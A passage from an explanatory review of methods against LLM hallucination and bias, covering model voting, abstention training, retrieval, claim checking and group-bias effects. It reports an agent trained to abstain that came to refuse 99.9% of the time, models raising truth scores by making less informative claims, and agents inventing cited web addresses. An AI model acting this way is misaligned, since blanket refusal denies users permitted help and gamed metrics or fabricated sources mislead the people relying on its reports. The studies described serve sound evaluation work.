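Manrique and colleagues go too far in concluding that majority voting doesn't help. The 15 models scored about 0.75 on average, and the vote beat 11 of them, so a lawyer who didn't know which model was best would have done well to poll them all. Some of the shared failures also came from flaws in the test. Two of the ten hardest questions concerned a government resolution that the models weren't given, and another had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

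The multiple-choice scores also overstate how reliable the models are. When the models wrote their own answers, none scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness, and only about half of the legal provisions they cited were correct.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, studies the limit on any method that picks one of the models' answers. If every model is wrong, the method must be wrong too:

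highest possible accuracy = 1 − share of questions that every model gets wrong

On MATH-500, all 67 models in the study failed the same 17 of 330 questions (5.2%), so no vote among them could score above 94.8%. This limit depends heavily on question format. At least one model answered each of 79 GPQA questions correctly when they were multiple-choice, but every model failed the same 10 of them (12.7%) when the models had to write their own answers. With only four options and dozens of models, at least one model is likely to pick the right answer by chance, which probably also inflates the 98.4% in the Colombian study.

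The correlation between pairs of models doesn't reveal this limit. Suppose models A, B and C each get two of four yes-or-no questions wrong, and any two of them share exactly one error. The errors could fall in either of these ways:

| | Wrong in case 1 | Wrong in case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | A, B and C | A and B |
| Question 2 | A | A and C |
| Question 3 | B | B and C |
| Question 4 | C | Nobody |
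| Highest possible accuracy | 75% | 100% |
| Accuracy of a majority vote | 75% | 25% |

The pairs are equally correlated in both cases, but only case 1 has a question that all three get wrong. Case 2 has the higher limit, but voting does much worse there, so a high limit doesn't mean that voting will come close to it.

Chen also formed all 455 possible trios from 15 models. On a hard set of questions, the majority vote scored an average of 10 points below the trio's best member, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one. But among models of similar accuracy, a varied trio beat three answers from the best single model by an average of 2.7 points.

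Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, reports larger gains. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 answers to each question, and four models from different companies, including Qwen, formed a panel and each solved the question once. Picking the answer the panel favoured got 17 of the 30 problems in a mathematics competition right, compared with 11 for a vote among Qwen's own answers. When Qwen scored its own answers and picked the best, it got 9. On GPQA, the panel's advantage was 2.6 points, which could be chance. These results fit with Chen's, because Liu compares the panel with repeated answers from one model, not with the panel's best member.

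### Teaching a model to abstain

Simply telling a model that wrong answers are penalised may not make it abstain. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models that they would earn one point for a right answer, earn none for "I don't know" and lose up to 100 for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure, by the same threshold rule that Kalai and colleagues propose for exams. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. Gemini 4's low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience suggests that some newer models abstain much more readily.

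Mohamadi and colleagues then built the penalty into training. The model attempts a problem, a program marks the answer, and training makes higher-scoring responses more likely. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on hard mathematics problems with several penalties:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | About 0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6% |
| 10 | 63% | 2.8% | 34% |

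The first step is worthwhile, since it avoids about five wrong answers for every right answer lost. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 loses about seven right answers for every further wrong answer avoided. That might make sense for questions about drug doses, but it makes little sense for homework.

The software can recover some of the lost answers by passing each unanswered question to a less cautious model. This raised accuracy to 90.0% with an average of only 1.58 queries per problem. But the last model in the chain was not trained to abstain, so most of the wrong answers return too.

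Abstention training can also go badly wrong. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a reward of just 0.05 for refusing led a search agent to refuse 99.9% of the time. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, explain how this can happen. Once a model abstains nearly every time, it produces almost no right answers for training to reward, so it gets stuck. They replace the average reward with a different training goal:

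(1 − c) × log(chance of success) + c × log(chance of avoiding an error)

Here c, between 0 and 1, sets how cautious the model should be. The logarithms keep rare successes important. Raising the chance of success from 1% to 2% adds only 0.01 to an average reward, but it raises the logarithm as much as going from 40% to 80% does.

They trained Qwen3-4B this way, with a phrase in each prompt to set the level of caution. Compared with the phrase that told the model always to try, the most cautious phrase cut wrong answers on the AIME mathematics competition from 79.1% to 8.9% and right answers by only 3.1 points. The model could solve only about a fifth of the problems, so under the most cautious phrase it declined nearly three quarters of them. When it did answer, it was right about two thirds of the time.

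Making a model more cautious doesn't always mean it gets fewer answers right. In the game Minesweeper, where one wrong move ends the game, similar training raised the share of games won from 67.4% to 77.4% and cut the share lost to a mine from 17.0% to 6.0%. Arora and colleagues suggest that avoiding risky moves kept the model in positions from which it could still win. They haven't tested the method on coding agents or other long tasks.

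Unlike voting, training a model to abstain doesn't depend on its answers varying between runs. The training uses an answer key, so it penalises wrong answers whether or not the model repeats them. It is less clear whether the model then abstains on new questions where it would repeat an error, because the main results count all wrong answers together. Probes of a model's activations can detect some repeated errors, so the activations contain at least some information that training could use.

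### Giving a model documents to read

In retrieval-augmented generation, the software searches a database or the web for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. These passages can supply a rare fact that the model never learned, or correct a misconception that it would otherwise repeat.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, tested retrieval and abstention training separately and together. In their training, a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs 1. These are the averages for Llama 3.1-8B over four sets of factual questions:

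| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Retrieval only | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Abstention training only | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Both | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Retrieval gave Llama more right answers but also made it abstain less often, so the number of wrong answers didn't fall. It worked better for Qwen2.5-7B, whose wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 46.5%. Both are small models from 2024, and stronger ones may make better use of retrieved text. The training reduced wrong answers more than retrieval did in both models, and for Llama, combining the two worked better than either alone. Training that penalised abstention as heavily as a wrong answer increased wrong answers, to 63.3% for Llama without retrieval.

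A model with retrieval can still misread its documents or invent sources. Manrique and colleagues cite an earlier American study in which legal research tools with retrieval, marketed as free of hallucinations, gave wrong answers 17% to 33% of the time. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) checked the web addresses that models cited and found that eight models with web search had invented 4.8% of theirs. Two "deep research" agents, which run many searches before writing a long report, invented 10.7% overall. Google's agent invented 13.3% and OpenAI's 3.5%, possibly because OpenAI's cites only pages it has visited.

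The documents may also be wrong. Researchers can plant errors in them to measure how readily a model repeats those errors. For 418 questions, *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) prepares search results with three kinds of false answer: one that was once true or is easily confused with the truth, one that belongs to a different question, and one that is invented. Some of the invented answers are absurd, such as the year 54543 in place of 1971.

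Bias in the sources is harder to detect, because every document may be accurate. A model that searched for examples of people in a profession could reproduce the age gap that Guilbeault and colleagues found between women and men in online pictures, without stating anything false.

Citations can worsen such problems by making users less wary. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) warn in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* that citations may raise trust more than accuracy, since they are easier to display than to verify.

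### Checking answers and claims

A check can catch an error that a model repeats if it uses something the model didn't use the first time, such as a program for a mathematics problem. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, started with a majority vote over 16 answers to each of 150 competition problems, using three open models. The vote was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the 16 answers included the right one only 43% of the time, so a method that only chooses among existing answers could not have corrected most of the errors.

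They then had the same model write eight programs to solve each problem, ran them, and replaced the vote if enough programs agreed on a different answer. Requiring at least five to agree fixed 2.81 errors per 100 cases and introduced 0.67. Requiring six fixed 2.59 and introduced none. Having the model reason through the problem eight more times rarely changed the vote. Writing programs seems to have helped because it made the model approach the problem differently, but a program can run without errors and still solve the wrong problem.

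Answers from a second model helped when that model was stronger than the first, but the combination was never clearly better than the stronger model alone, which is cheaper. Letting models discuss a question doesn't guarantee an independent check either. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) finds that groups of small models can reach confident agreement on a false claim through discussion. Measuring the false agreement between two models, as Gorbett and colleagues did, is therefore worthwhile before relying on the pair.

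To check facts about the world, software splits a text into separate claims, searches for evidence on each one and has a model judge whether the evidence supports it. A developer can then correct or delete the claims that fail. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) gave five Qwen3 models search results for this kind of work. This helped them detect, locate and correct false statements, though the stronger models gained little. The weaker ones gained more but could still do worse than top models without search results.

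A checker can also have the right page and fail to use it. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), models were given search results and asked to check fact sheets that contained an outdated line. The models misrepresented their cited sources in 53 of the 91 cases where they missed the line, but in only 7 of the 485 where they caught it. Comparing each claim with the page it cites would therefore flag more than half of the missed errors, with few false alarms.

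Trials of claim checking also need to measure how much information remains after the check. According to *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, a model can raise the share of its claims that are true by making fewer, less informative claims. A checker that deleted every doubtful sentence would score well on that measure but might leave the reader with very little information.

### Effects on group bias

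The main results of these trials are counts of right and wrong answers, mostly in mathematics, science, law and general knowledge. The trials don't compare social groups, so a drop in hallucination isn't evidence that group bias also fell.

The most direct evidence comes from a test in which Marcuzzi and colleagues let models decline to choose. Most models' remaining answers leaned less towards the stereotype on BBQ, but Qwen3.6's leaned more towards it on RedditBias. The test didn't cover training that rewards declining. An employer who needs a decision also can't use a model that declines to make one.

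Voting could make group bias worse. In the earlier example, a screening model recommends an interview in 60% of runs under a man's name and 40% under a woman's. If the majority answer from five runs is used instead, the rates become 68% and 32%, and the gap grows from 20 points to more than 36. This is only arithmetic, but the gap will grow whenever a small preference puts the two rates on opposite sides of 50%.

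There is no direct test of retrieval here, but in a related experiment by Karvonen and Marks, adding text from a company's careers page to the prompt widened the racial gap in one model's hiring decisions. Real documents can therefore make a model's decisions less fair, even if they would make its factual answers more accurate.

### Matching tests and remedies to errors

The remedies for group bias in this table come from the hospital study and from the trials of activation editing.

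| Error | Test that reveals it | Remedy that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer that varies between runs | Repeat the question and measure semantic entropy | Voting, if the right answer is the most common; otherwise abstention |
| Wrong answer that one model repeats | An answer key, or a model that makes different mistakes | A program or reliable source; possibly abstention training |
| Wrong answer that many models share | An answer key or outside source | A program or reliable source |
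| Error copied from a retrieved document | Plant false answers in the search results | Better sources, checked against each other |
| Group bias in a language model's decisions | Paired-input tests on the real task | Activation editing, in open-weight models |
| Group bias from predicting the wrong thing | Compare the true needs of people with equal scores | A better prediction target |
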